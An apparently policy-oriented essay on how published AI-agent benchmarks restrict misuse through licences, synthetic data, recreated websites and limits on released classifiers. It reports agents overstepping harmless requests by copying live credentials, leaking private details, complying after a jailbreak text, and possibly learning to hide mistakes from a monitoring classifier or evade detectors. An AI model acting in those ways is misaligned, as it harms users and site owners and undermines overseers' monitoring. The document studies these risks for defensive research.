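Suppose a team has built 40 security tasks, each with a working exploit as its reference solution, and wants to publish everything except the exploits. At USENIX Security, it could give the exploits to the reviewers in confidence, cite adversarial risk and publish the rest. At NeurIPS, it would have to argue that the exploits qualify for the rare exception and find a suitable system for checking people who apply for access. If it couldn't do both, it could publish the exploits, remove them from the benchmark or submit the paper elsewhere.

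With confidential review, the reviewers can confirm that the exploits work, but a researcher who doubts the benchmark a year later can't. For papers about closed models, NeurIPS already lets authors limit access to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. The same arrangement could work for exploits, but someone would have to keep processing applications for access long after the conference.

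## Licences and terms of use

A team that publishes a benchmark has to tell other people what they may do with the files. It usually does this with a licence, in which the copyright owner permits others to copy, change and share a work, often on conditions. Some teams add terms of use or a note about what the files are for. Writing these takes much less work than inventing new data or vetting applicants, which makes them a tempting safeguard. Whether they restrain anyone depends on the wording and on what happens when someone ignores them.

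### What a benchmark inherits

Benchmark teams usually reuse contest challenges, open-source programs, older benchmarks and web pages, most of which belong to someone else. Releasing this material "under its original terms" means that the original owner's licence still applies to that part of the benchmark. The team can pass on the permissions it received, along with any duties attached, but it can't grant broader ones.

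One release can contain many licences. In *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, a guide to running ExploitGym, Huang (2026) reports that the benchmark's code is under the Apache-2.0 licence, while the task data keeps the licences of the projects it came from, which the researchers list in a separate file. The Linux kernel, for example, is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a compiled kernel must also make its source code available, so a researcher who passes on a kernel task must do the same.

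Inherited terms can even prevent authors from adding a safeguard. The GPL bars anyone who redistributes the code from imposing further restrictions on recipients, so ExploitGym couldn't publish the kernel code on condition that nobody uses it to practise attacks. It could attach that condition to its original files, such as the harness, but an attacker could write another harness and still use the kernel.

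Some sources, commonly scraped web pages, come with no licence. The benchmark's developers then have no permissions to pass on, and a licence on the whole release can mislead users. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licences change as people reuse datasets and models, describes this problem with Books3, a collection of book texts. Developers released models trained on Books3 under their own terms, without any sign to users that the rights to the books had never been established.

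Even a correct copyright licence doesn't show that the people named on a scraped page agreed to appear in a dataset, or that the website's terms of service allowed the copying.

### What permissive licences allow

MIT, Apache-2.0 and CC BY are called permissive licences because they impose few conditions. The MIT licence lets anyone use software "without restriction" as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache-2.0 adds a patent clause and further requirements, such as marking changed files. CC BY, which is more common for text and data, requires users to credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate changes.

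All these conditions concern copying and credit, not the user's purpose. A spammer can train an agent on trajectories released under CC BY without breaching the licence, and needs to credit the source only when sharing the trajectories.

The omission is deliberate. Under the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for open-source software, a licence may not exclude any field of use. This rule lets a company combine code from hundreds of projects without asking whether each author approves of its business, and it partly explains why ExploitGym had so much software to build on.

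The permissive licences Apache-2.0 and CC BY are irrevocable for anyone who keeps to their conditions. Authors who later worry about misuse can put stricter terms on the next version, but people with the old version can go on using and sharing it under the old terms.

The criminal law on computer intrusion applies whatever licence a benchmark carries. ExploitGym's permissive licence lets people copy its harness but does not authorise them to break into other people's servers, and it adds no barrier to misuse beyond the criminal law.

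### Intended-use statements and behavioural-use licences

Authors who want to discourage misuse while keeping a standard licence often write an intended-use statement. In an appendix to the ClawBench paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the files as "intended for research on realistic web-agent evaluation" and "not intended for" deploying autonomous agents on third-party websites, or for getting around access controls, anti-bot systems or terms of service.

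Read literally, this excludes ClawBench's own experiments, in which agents worked on 144 websites that belonged to other people. The researchers presumably meant real use rather than testing, but a reader has to guess how to tell the two apart. A commercial developer who runs the tasks every night to improve a product could plausibly claim to be doing either.

The statement also relies on other documents for binding terms. It contains a request to use the tasks, recordings and code only in accordance with "their accompanying licenses and documentation". If an accompanying licence is permissive, someone who uses those files to get past a website's defences has gone against the authors' wishes but has probably not broken the licence.

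*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is released under licences that allow more than its stated intended use. The benchmark tests whether coding agents overstep on harmless requests, for instance by copying a live password into a file when the user asked only for a database migration. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The researchers describe the benchmark as "intended solely for research" and "not intended for attacking production systems", and want anything derived from it to stay in research. But on the same page they release the scenarios under CC BY and the code under MIT, and both licences let anyone adapt the material for any purpose.

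Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use the scenarios to make someone else's agent overstep. An adversary would probably start with the 26 scenarios, out of 1,000, that worked on at least 80% of the combinations of agent and model that the researchers tried them on. The researchers give three reasons why the risk is limited: the passwords in the files are fake, the detection rules do not explain how to exploit anything, and the documentation describes the benchmark as an evaluation tool. The first two hold for every user, however malicious, but the third affects only people willing to respect that description.

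Intended-use statements can still help well-meaning users. ClawBench also asks researchers to follow websites' policies, avoid heavy automated traffic and not add tasks that create real obligations. A student who has never run an agent on live websites may not have thought of these precautions.

A behavioural-use licence goes further by making permission depend on how people use the work. Google's terms for its Gemma models are an example from outside benchmarks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, quotes two clauses from them. One restricts certain uses, including producing pornography. The other requires anyone who shares Gemma or a model derived from it to give every recipient "a copy of this Agreement". Without the second clause, the restrictions would bind only the first person to download the model.

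| | Permissive licence | Intended-use statement | Behavioural-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ExploitGym's code, according to Huang | ClawBench | Gemma |
| Form of the wording | Permission, with duties about notices | "not intended for" | "You must", with a list of restricted uses |
| What users have to do | Keep notices and mark changes | Follow the accompanying licences | Avoid the listed uses and pass the terms on |
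| If a user attacks a stranger's system | No breach of the licence | Probably no breach, unless a licence also forbids it | A breach, if the list covers attacks |

Behavioural-use terms are difficult to word. A ban on "attacks" would stop a security team from testing an exploit against its own server. A ban on running the files against a system "without the owner's permission" is better, but it doesn't cover someone who privately trains a model on the benchmark and later uses the model in attacks.

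Such terms can also deter people who mean no harm, especially careful users. A company that accepts only standard open-source licences may avoid the benchmark altogether, and the terms can conflict with licences inherited from existing code, such as the GPL.

### From a breach to a penalty

Suppose a harness comes with the condition that nobody may run it against a system without the owner's permission, and someone does. For the condition to have any effect through enforcement, several things have to happen:

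1. The user has to see it, or at least have had a fair chance to. Someone who copies the files from another site may never meet the original terms. If an agent fetches and installs the files, perhaps no person reads them, and the agents in ScrapeBench usually broke websites' rules even after opening them.
2. The copyright owner has to learn of the breach. A paper or product that uses the harness is easy to find. An attack leaves traces on the victim's system, but these rarely show which harness the attacker used, let alone which benchmark trained the model.
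3. The owner has to find out who the user is. A public download doesn't normally give the owner a name, whereas access by application does.
4. The owner has to act, for example by complaining to the user's employer, asking a hosting site to remove a copy, or suing. A lawsuit is expensive for a university group, and more so if the user lives in another country.

The last three steps multiply:

**chance of a penalty = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of action**

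The following figures are invented. If a company breaks the condition in a product, the owner might have a 50% chance of noticing, would certainly know who was responsible, and might act half the time. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 25%. If an anonymous intruder breaks it, with a 2% chance of detection, a 5% chance of identification and an owner equally likely to act, the chance of a penalty is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The intruder already risks prison for the break-in, so even a much higher chance of a copyright claim would add little deterrence.

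Companies and universities often comply long before the last step because they have reputations to protect and lawyers or research offices that read licences. NeurIPS also asks authors whether they have credited the owners of existing material and respected its licence, so a reviewer may question a researcher who ignores the terms. But the people licences influence most easily are mostly not the ones who send spam or break into systems.

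There is some overlap, though, especially in scraping. A firm that sells scraped data or automated reviews may have a registered name, a bank account and customers, and in some countries part of its business may be legal. A licence condition could give such a firm a reason to avoid a benchmark even where criminal law does not. This makes behavioural-use terms more promising for web benchmarks than for exploit benchmarks, although none of the evidence below tests that.

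A condition that restricts training could also cover AI companies, whose general models are probably the main way benchmarks help attackers. A ban on attacks doesn't cover these companies, because training on a security benchmark isn't an attack. But outsiders can rarely tell what a company trained on, and a ban on training would also exclude defenders who want a model that repairs flaws.

Enforcement also needs a valid legal claim. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights or outputs, so a licence on them may have no legal basis. They also found developers had suspended some accounts but had never gone to court over such terms.

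Benchmarks are in a somewhat stronger position, because copyright normally protects code and task descriptions that people wrote. It is much less likely to protect trajectories, which consist mostly of text and actions produced by a model. In the United States, for example, copyright requires a human author. The owner's claim may therefore be weakest for some of the files that are most useful for training an attacking agent. A contract can cover material that copyright doesn't protect, but it binds only people who agreed to it, and a notice on a public download page is an unreliable way to get agreement.

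### How often terms disappear

Even honest users often omit the licence terms when they reuse or share material. Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets, and GitHub, where they share code.

The first problem is that licence information is often missing. *Don't Trust the Label* cites earlier audits in which 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no licence tag that the auditors could recognise. More than 96% of the items with a permissive label lacked the full licence text that the licence required. Including that text is about the easiest condition a licence can impose, so people who skip it will probably not take more care with a long list of forbidden uses.

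A missing licence label doesn't cancel the owner's rights, and *Don't Trust the Label* makes the related point that poor labelling doesn't remove obligations. But people are unlikely to follow a condition they can't find.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects to see what happens to licence terms when a work is reused. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they released the result under permissive terms that dropped restrictive clauses. That percentage is a share of all such cases, so if some of the models had no restrictive clauses, the rate among those that did was higher.

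The sample is very large, but the figure is only indirect evidence about misuse. Restrictive clauses can ban commercial use as well as harmful use, and the headline rate doesn't separate the two. An application can also have the wrong licence and do no harm.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that when people adapted a model and changed its licence, they usually moved from commercial licences towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences, like the GPL, require adapted versions to keep the same terms). A single ordering of the licences accounted for 84% of all changes. Some of these changes may have broken the earlier licence. If someone adapts Gemma and labels the result MIT, for example, the next user doesn't see the restrictions that Google's terms required that person to pass on.

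Carelessness may explain much of this. The study counted 162 kinds of licence on Hugging Face, and a person uploading a model could easily pick one just because it is familiar.

Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, but it helps only developers who want to comply. *Don't Trust the Label* points out that the tools companies use to check software components don't follow the whole path from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub.

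A team might publish a security benchmark environment under a behavioural-use licence, after which a second team records trajectories in it, a third trains an open-weight model on those trajectories, and an attacker downloads the model. The licence condition can be lost at each handover. Even if everyone copied it, it may not bind the attacker, because it is unsettled whether a licence on training data binds users of the resulting model at all.

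### Withdrawn datasets and re-uploaded copies

Withdrawing a dataset is a stronger step than restricting it, but copies pose the same problem. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three well-known datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two of the three, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance, but copies and modified versions remained available and researchers went on using them.

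These users were mostly academics who published under their own names, so a withdrawal should reach them more easily than most. Some may not have known about the withdrawal, especially if they had downloaded a modified version under a different name. An anonymous attacker has even less reason to stop. But the study covers photographs and videos of people, and a benchmark made of old software flaws may lose its value faster as better benchmarks replace it.

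Re-uploaded copies of a benchmark may lack its licence terms, even when the original is still available. Under a permissive licence, anyone may post a copy if they keep the notices. A behavioural-use licence may also allow this, provided the copy includes the restrictions. Hugging Face offers 98 standard licence categories, but terms written for one benchmark fall outside them, under a label such as "other". That label doesn't list what is forbidden, so users have to open the licence file, which the person who made the copy may have left out.

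The original owner can ask the platform to remove a copy that lacks the required terms. This is one of the few kinds of enforcement that a small research group can manage, because the breach is public and the platform doesn't need to know the uploader's real name. Removal stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect anyone who already has the files.

Some authors also put a request in the files themselves. Andriushchenko and colleagues added a canary string to AgentHarm's repository. Developers can search for this distinctive piece of text when they assemble training data and leave the tasks out. The string can survive copying better than a separate licence file, as long as people copy it along with the tasks. It is meant to prevent training on the tasks from inflating test scores, but it relies on developers' cooperation, because someone who wants to train on the tasks can delete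 the string or not look for it.

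## Synthetic, fictional and recreated data

Many benchmark teams replace real people, secrets, tools or websites with imitations before they publish, because a licence restrains only those who respect it, while a fake password is useless to anyone who obtains it. This protects anyone who would otherwise have appeared in the files or been affected by the agent's actions, but it does much less to limit what a model can learn from the benchmark.

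### Four kinds of replacement

*AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025) tests whether web agents reveal personal details that a task doesn't require. Annotators wrote 123 short plots, each with a list of sensitive facts, and a language model turned each plot into two versions of a chat, email thread or note. This meant the test didn't need real people's private messages. In one plot, two friends discuss how to cope with a cat allergy, and the sensitive facts are an employer and a home address. The agent has to write a forum post about the allergy without including either. GPT-4o leaked sensitive details in 36% of the 246 tasks, but none of the details belonged to a real person.

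SNARE, the test of whether coding agents overstep harmless requests, uses passwords that don't work. In its database task, the working folder holds a settings file with two fake production credentials. They look realistic because the test depends on the agent treating them as real. A program then checks whether the agent used them where it shouldn't have. Qu and colleagues also inspected the files by hand and found no real personal information. Publishing working passwords would itself be a security breach, and using fake ones avoids this with very little effort.

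Andriushchenko and colleagues gave AgentHarm 104 simulated tools, each a small program that returns a prepared reply and changes nothing outside itself. In the passport task, for example, the search tool returns the same two invented addresses whenever the query contains the word "passport", so repeating the task would not teach an agent how to find a forger.

Recreated websites are the most ambitious of the four. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes using a coding agent to build working copies of commercial sites, with their own pages and databases. An agent that opens fifty accounts on a copy doesn't affect the real company's site.

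| Practice | Example | Whom it protects | What stays real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal data | AgentDAM | People whose messages the test would otherwise use | The steps of posting, commenting and filling in forms |
| Placeholder credentials | SNARE | Owners of the accounts that real passwords would open | The agent's tendency to copy secrets it finds |
| Simulated tools | AgentHarm | People who would receive the agent's emails or orders | The model's decision to help or refuse |
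| Recreated websites | Chae and colleagues | Site owners and their users, while the agent practises | Page layouts and the order of steps |

### How a coding agent rebuilds a website

The method of Chae and colleagues has four steps:

1. A coding agent that uses GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real site, such as one for apartment rentals. It writes the pages, the program behind them and a database of realistic listings. It also writes a script that resets the site, and a software library that lets other programs query the database.
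2. The coding agent opens the copy in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, reports the faults it finds and repairs them.
3. A language model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a short checking program. One task asks for the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program looks up the answer in the database, which confirms that the task is possible and gives the verifier something to check against.
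4. A small model attempts the tasks through the browser. The verifier checks each attempt, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the successful trajectories.

Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The process failed for 39 of 136 sites, often because the coding agent had not written a script to start the server, and the researchers trained on the other 97. Four graduate students checked a sample and found that the sites' functions worked about 90% of the time, but only 76% of the verifiers judged the task correctly. Verifiers were most often wrong because resetting a site could change its data, so the stored answer no longer matched.

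The copies run in a sandbox with no access to the outside network. The agent's browser can load the copy, but links to the real site should not work. The network is presumably blocked only after the copies are built, since the coding agent's instructions call for pictures from an online photo library.

Chae and colleagues also state that the software library leaves out payments, authentication and personal information. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The coding agent's instructions specify a library that covers authentication, the graduate students tested signing up and logging in, and the published tasks include creating an account on a copy of the van-rental site U-Haul, though that task stops at the subtotal, before any payment. Even if the library contains nothing about logins, the agent can still learn to log in, because it learns this through the page and never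 uses the library.

### Transfer to real websites

Transfer means that training on the copies improves performance elsewhere. Chae and colleagues measured it on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, and on a shortened version of WebArena, whose sites run on researchers' machines. They did not train on any site that appeared in the tests.

A larger project followed in November. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes how 57 contributors used coding agents to recreate 153 sites. Reviewers compared each copy with the original and sent faults back for repair. Nearly a third of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks require the agent to log in, and 448 involve a booking or other transaction. The project used 2,288 of the tasks to train a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.

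| Trained on copies | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | WebArena, short version | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Chae and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena, short version | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| WebHarbor, 4B model | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0% | 70.4% |
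| WebHarbor, 4B model | WebVoyager (live) | 60.2% | 81.2% |
| WebHarbor, 4B model | WebArena, 226 tasks | 26.1% | 28.8% |

All seven results improved, though the last one only slightly. The gains in the first four rows are large relative to the models' starting scores, but the trained models still failed most of the tasks. For Llama, training on a public collection of existing agent trajectories did almost as well on the live sites, raising its score to 24.1%, although Chae and colleagues suspect that the collection overlapped with the test.

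*WebHarbor* has the best evidence on transfer because it compares training on copies with training on the real web. An earlier project, OpenWebRL, trained a model on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. The WebHarbor team started with the same partly trained model and used the same reinforcement-learning method and harness, but trained it only on copies. Their model scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, compared with 74.1% for the model trained on live sites, even though none of WebVoyager's 15 sites was in its training set. On Online-Mind2Web, the scores were 70.4% and 67.0%. OpenWebRL's scores come from its own earlier tests, and live websites change, so the smaller gap may not mean much.

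The model trained on copied websites had its largest advantage over OpenWebRL's model on the tasks that are riskiest to practise on real sites. It led by 13.3 percentage points on WebHarbor tasks that involve logging in and by 21.4 points on WebArena transactions. Recreated websites seem to be better than the live web for training these skills, which include opening accounts and submitting forms, things a spammer also needs an agent to do.

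Microsoft has used synthetic sites for the same purpose. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six, including an email service and a marketplace, so that their agent could practise irreversible steps such as sending a message. They had trained its predecessor to stop before such steps. The new agent learns to ask the user for permission and then proceed, and the researchers discard any training run in which it doesn't ask. This protects an honest user from an unwanted purchase, but it wouldn't stop a spammer, who would give permission. Microsoft released the model's weights under the MIT licence. The synthetic sites supplied only 12.8% of the training data, so the model's scores don't show how much the sites contributed.

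The transfer is less useful for abuse than the table suggests, partly because the tests on live sites mostly exclude websites' defences. Chae and colleagues dropped tasks on sites that block agents, which cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 220, and *WebHarbor* leaves out attempts that ended at a CAPTCHA. In the WebHarbor team's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The results therefore show that agents get better at using sites that let them in, but a spammer also has to get past the defences, and the copied sites offer little practice at that.

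The other limit is that the strongest models hardly need the training. GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of WebHarbor's test tasks, compared with 30.0% for the small model trained on WebHarbor. The training mainly helps people who want a cheap model they can run on their own hardware, without a provider's filters. Many have good reasons, such as privacy, but this kind of model never refused a misuse task in the phone experiments.

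### What ATBench shows about synthetic trajectories

In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), even the agent's actions are synthetic. Language models wrote the benchmark's 1,000 complete trajectories, including the user's requests, the tool calls and the tools' replies. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. The researchers then generated 2,000 more trajectories and fine-tuned a small model on them. The model's accuracy on R-Judge, an older test of the same skill, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

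*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) took most of its agent records from other research datasets. Of its 569 records, 414 came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and 81 came from ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 imitated the tools. Annotators constructed another 55. Li and colleagues describe R-Judge as a collection of real agent records, and conclude that their synthetic data capture patterns that hold for real agents. Their experiment is good evidence of transfer from one research dataset to another, but much weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use. Li and colleagues also caution against treating their trajectories as identical to those of deployed agents.

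The model also learned to judge trajectories rather than carry out tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether synthetic trajectories would help an attacker. Cyber-Zero is more relevant because its simulated command-line sessions made a model better at hacking-contest challenges.

### Realism helps research and misuse

A synthetic task is safe to publish if nothing an agent learns from it works on a real system, but then a high score is poor evidence of real ability. A task that teaches skills that do work on real systems is useful both to researchers and to people who want to misuse agents.

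Recreated websites belong to the second case. In WebHarbor's tests, four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on its copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites, but ranked in the same order. The matching ranking makes the copies a reasonable way to compare agents. It also suggests that the copies require much the same skills as the originals, which is why training on them works.

Researchers are making synthetic sites more realistic. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its generated sites. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues checked and repaired 500 synthetic environments, which raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8% and improved transfer to three other benchmarks. The repairs were worth making because a benchmark full of impossible tasks is a bad test, but they also made the environments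 better for training any agent.

Chae and colleagues suggest limiting the realism of sensitive steps. This could reduce misuse, but WebHarbor's copies helped most with logins and transactions, so a team that left those steps out would lose much of the reason for building copies.

The conflict is milder for benchmarks that measure compliance. AgentHarm mainly tests whether a model will agree to contact a forger, and a crude imitation of a search engine is enough for that. Similarly, an agent that copies a fake password into the wrong file would presumably copy a real one if it can't tell the difference. These benchmarks can therefore be useful without containing much that would help train an attacker's model.

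Some realism still matters, though, because what a model says about privacy can differ from what it does as an agent. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked models whether it was acceptable to share the sensitive details. GPT-4o gave the private answer 91.5% of the time, but kept the details private in only 63.8% of tasks when it acted as an agent. The paper concludes that questioning models overestimates their privacy in general, but its main results don't support this. The two Llama models did better as agents (88.2% each) than when questioned (74.8% and 81.7%). The paper seems to have used the agents' task-completion rates in its comparison by mistake, since the numbers match those and not the privacy scores.

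A benchmark with simulated tools can also produce harmful findings. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a fixed piece of text designed to overcome refusals raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. Anthropic's customers used the same model, so the text might well have worked outside the benchmark.

### AgentDAM's reason for having no safeguards

On the NeurIPS checklist, Zharmagambetov and colleagues marked safeguards as "not applicable" because their data are "either synthetic or fictional" and they release no model. Using synthetic or fictional data addresses privacy concerns well, since nobody can use the files to harass a real person, steal an identity or log in to someone's account.

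It doesn't address what an agent could learn. In 192 of the 246 tasks, the agent writes a forum post, a comment, a bug report or a message to a shop. The researchers released their code, and the benchmark includes a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, for example by looking for the new post's title on the forum. Someone could use that check as a reward to train an agent that posts reliably. Elsewhere on the checklist, the researchers write that they "don't assume that anyone will use it as a train set", but that statement doesn't prevent anyone from doing so.

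Withholding a model isn't much of an obstacle either if the tasks and verifier are public. Chae and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two data-centre graphics cards, which a small group could rent.

AgentDAM probably adds very little for a spammer, because its websites come from WebArena and a related benchmark, both already public, and it has only eight types of task. The answer doesn't mention these facts, which would have justified the lack of safeguards much better than the word "synthetic". That word applies equally to far more useful training material, such as TarantuBench's ten thousand synthetic web applications, every one of which has a working vulnerability.

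The word "synthetic" can also mislead readers about what the files contain. *WebForge* fills its generated sites with real images, product information and news text from sites such as Amazon, and *WebHarbor* uses some images downloaded from the original websites. A news story can name real people, and someone may own the rights to the images. Authors who rely on synthetic data as a safeguard need to check each part of the release, as Qu and colleagues did with their files.

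### Practising on a private copy

A benchmark can spread the method used to build it, even if it contains no real data. For a few dollars, someone could copy a particular website and train an agent for it. Chae and colleagues tested a harmless version of this by copying individual WebArena sites and training an agent on each copy over repeated rounds. The agent's performance improved over successive rounds, most clearly on the shop and the content-management site.

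A company could use a private copy of a site to build a better assistant for its own customers. For someone planning abuse, the copy removes one of the main obstacles to repeated attempts, since no real site can lock an account or record the failures. Chae and colleagues name large-scale scraping and account abuse among the possible misuses. They recommend copying sites only with permission, which someone planning abuse is unlikely to seek.

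The experiment doesn't show how well such practice would work against a commercial website. WebArena's sites have no serious defences against bots. A copy made from screenshots can reproduce only what a visitor sees, so the agent would first encounter the site's rate limits and fraud checks on the real site.

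## Limiting the classifiers released with a benchmark

Some benchmark teams train a classifier to label trajectories, for example as successful or unsafe, and release it with their tasks. Anyone can then run the classifier on their own trajectories, even if the benchmark uses fictional data. To limit what people can do with it, a team can restrict the classifier's capacity, meaning how much it can learn and express. Capacity depends on the size of the model, the number of labels and the detail of the output.

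### Why benchmarks include classifiers

A classifier saves people from reading every trajectory, and it can also find faults that a check of the final result misses. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 trajectories from agents that used six open-weight models. The agent passed the task's check in 31,135 of them. In 2,904 of these successful runs (9.33%), a language model found faults such as ignoring an error or saving something before working out what the user meant.

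Other classifiers are more useful to websites. Some detect automated visitors by their behaviour, and Lugoloobi and colleagues built one that identifies which model is controlling an agent.

### How people could misuse them

Someone training an agent for spam could use a released classifier as a reward, just as they could use a verifier. Even a classifier unrelated to spam, such as one that detects when an agent ignores errors, could help them train a more reliable spam agent.

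Someone who wants an agent to go unnoticed can also run a released detector privately and change the agent's behaviour until the detector stops flagging it, without any website seeing the failed attempts. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar risk with its classifier, which monitors a team of agents and raises an alarm at the first decisive mistake. Agents could learn to hide their mistakes from the classifier, so the paper recommends updating it regularly and combining it with other evidence.

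The third misuse is identifying which model controls a visiting agent. A website owner who knows this can block that model or show it false information, which an inspector who visits with a different model might never see. Related techniques can recognise returning human visitors from the properties of their browsers.

### Four possible limits

| Limit | What an attacker loses | What an honest user loses |
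|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Some accuracy | The same accuracy |
| Fewer labels | Fine distinctions, such as the exact model behind an agent | Help with diagnosing a fault |
| Yes-or-no output without scores | A graded reward, and a sign of how close an attempt came to escaping notice | The ability to rank alarms or set a stricter threshold |
| No release of weights | A ready-made classifier | A ready-made classifier, and an easy way to check the published results |

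A classifier's size is a poor guide to how well it does a narrow task. AgentForesight's seven-billion-parameter classifier was much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, at finding the exact step where a run went wrong. The best fingerprinting classifier is only about six megabytes.

Leaving out the scores is also a weak limit if the weights are released. A language model that outputs one of a few labels first calculates a probability for each, and anyone with the weights can read those probabilities. The limit works only if the author keeps the weights private and answers queries through an online service. Even then, an attacker could submit many trajectories and train a copy on the answers.

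A yes-or-no classifier can still give detailed feedback if it is run often. AgentForesight's classifier gives a verdict after every step, so a 30-step trajectory can produce up to 30 verdicts. Together, these are a much more informative reward than one verdict at the end.

The main drawback of leaving out scores is that honest users can't tell strong alarms from weak ones. On OpenClawBench's 2,646 test trajectories, the main detector raised 482 alarms, 164 of them false. With scores, an operator could check the most suspicious cases first. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving AgentForesight's users a calibrated confidence for each alarm, meaning one that matches how often such alarms are right. They also recommend not letting an alarm stop an agent automatically.

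### Fingerprinting browser agents

In the May 2026 study, Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models attempt the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions on Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A small program in each page recorded the agent's clicks, key presses, scrolling and timing. The researchers reduced each recording to 41 features, such as the average pause between actions and the share of clicks on links. They used 525 tasks for training and split the rest almost equally between tuning and testing.

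The classifier didn't have to tell agents from people. The researchers assumed that the website had already done so, which left a choice among 14 models. They measured accuracy with the F1 score. For each model, this combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it names that model) with recall (the share of that model's visits it identifies):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

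The table gives the average F1 across the 14 models. Guessing at random would score about 7%.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia, FRAMES | Amazon, WebShop | Amazon, DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 79.4% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 66.8% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 67.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 60.9% |

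The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The averages are more useful for judging the risk, and they suggest that limiting the classifier's capacity would achieve little. Replacing XGBoost with logistic regression, a far simpler method, lowers performance by only 10 to 12 points. Reducing the number of labels doesn't help much either. Grouping the 14 models into ten families raised accuracy slightly, and an attacker may only need to know the family.

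Short visits are harder to identify. The average score was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred. The classifier is also much less reliable at detecting that a visitor is a model it wasn't trained on.

### What withholding the classifier would cost an attacker

An attacker who has the published recordings but no trained classifier could train XGBoost to recognise all 14 models in about three seconds. Repeating the researchers' search over 40 combinations of settings, with three training runs each, would take about six minutes for one set of tasks, or 24 minutes for all four. If a rented computer costs $1 an hour, the full search would cost about 40 cents.

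An attacker without the recordings would have to spend more. The researchers paid $2,890 in fees to run five of the models, or about $0.55 for each of 5,250 sessions. They report that training on less than a third of the training recordings gives nearly the best accuracy. To add one new commercial model to a set with 150 training tasks, an attacker might therefore need 50 sessions, which would cost about $28.

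The paper is inconsistent about this result. The main text describes using fewer recordings, but the graph's caption describes using only the beginning of every recording. If the caption is right, the attacker might need all 150 sessions, which would cost about $83 at full length.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue in their checklist answer that restricting access would barely hinder an attacker. These costs make the argument convincing for the classifier. The argument is somewhat weaker for the recordings, because having to set up a harness and pay for sessions might put off a casual troublemaker.

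### When data or labels are scarce

Restriction could matter more if the attacker had no suitable data for training a replacement. The same study shows how quickly recordings lose their value when conditions change:

| What changed | Models to choose from | Trained on matching recordings | Trained on other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 14 | 70.9–81.3% | 26.0–29.7% |
| Harness | 6 | 79.5–82.7% | 9.9–21.4% |
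| Agents' instructions | 4 | 95.5% | 44.3% |

With the wrong harness, the classifier did about as well as guessing, which would score 17%. The last row comes from a test of a possible defence, in which the researchers told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure. The existing classifier did worse on this behaviour, but a retrained one did better than the original had on ordinary behaviour. An agent that has practised against a published classifier might similarly fail to evade a website's own classifier if the website retrains it.

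In all three cases, though, the published classifier becomes unreliable along with the published recordings, so withholding it would protect hardly anyone. The attacker needs new recordings of the right agent on the right website. Anyone who can run the agent can make these, and can label them without extra work because they know which model it uses.

Withholding a classifier makes more sense when outsiders can't easily build their own. For example, they may not have access to a company's internal agent, and a detector of fake accounts may depend on thousands of cases that staff confirmed by hand. Withholding a classifier trained on such data could hinder attackers, provided that the owner also keeps the data private.

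### OpenClawBench's anomaly detectors

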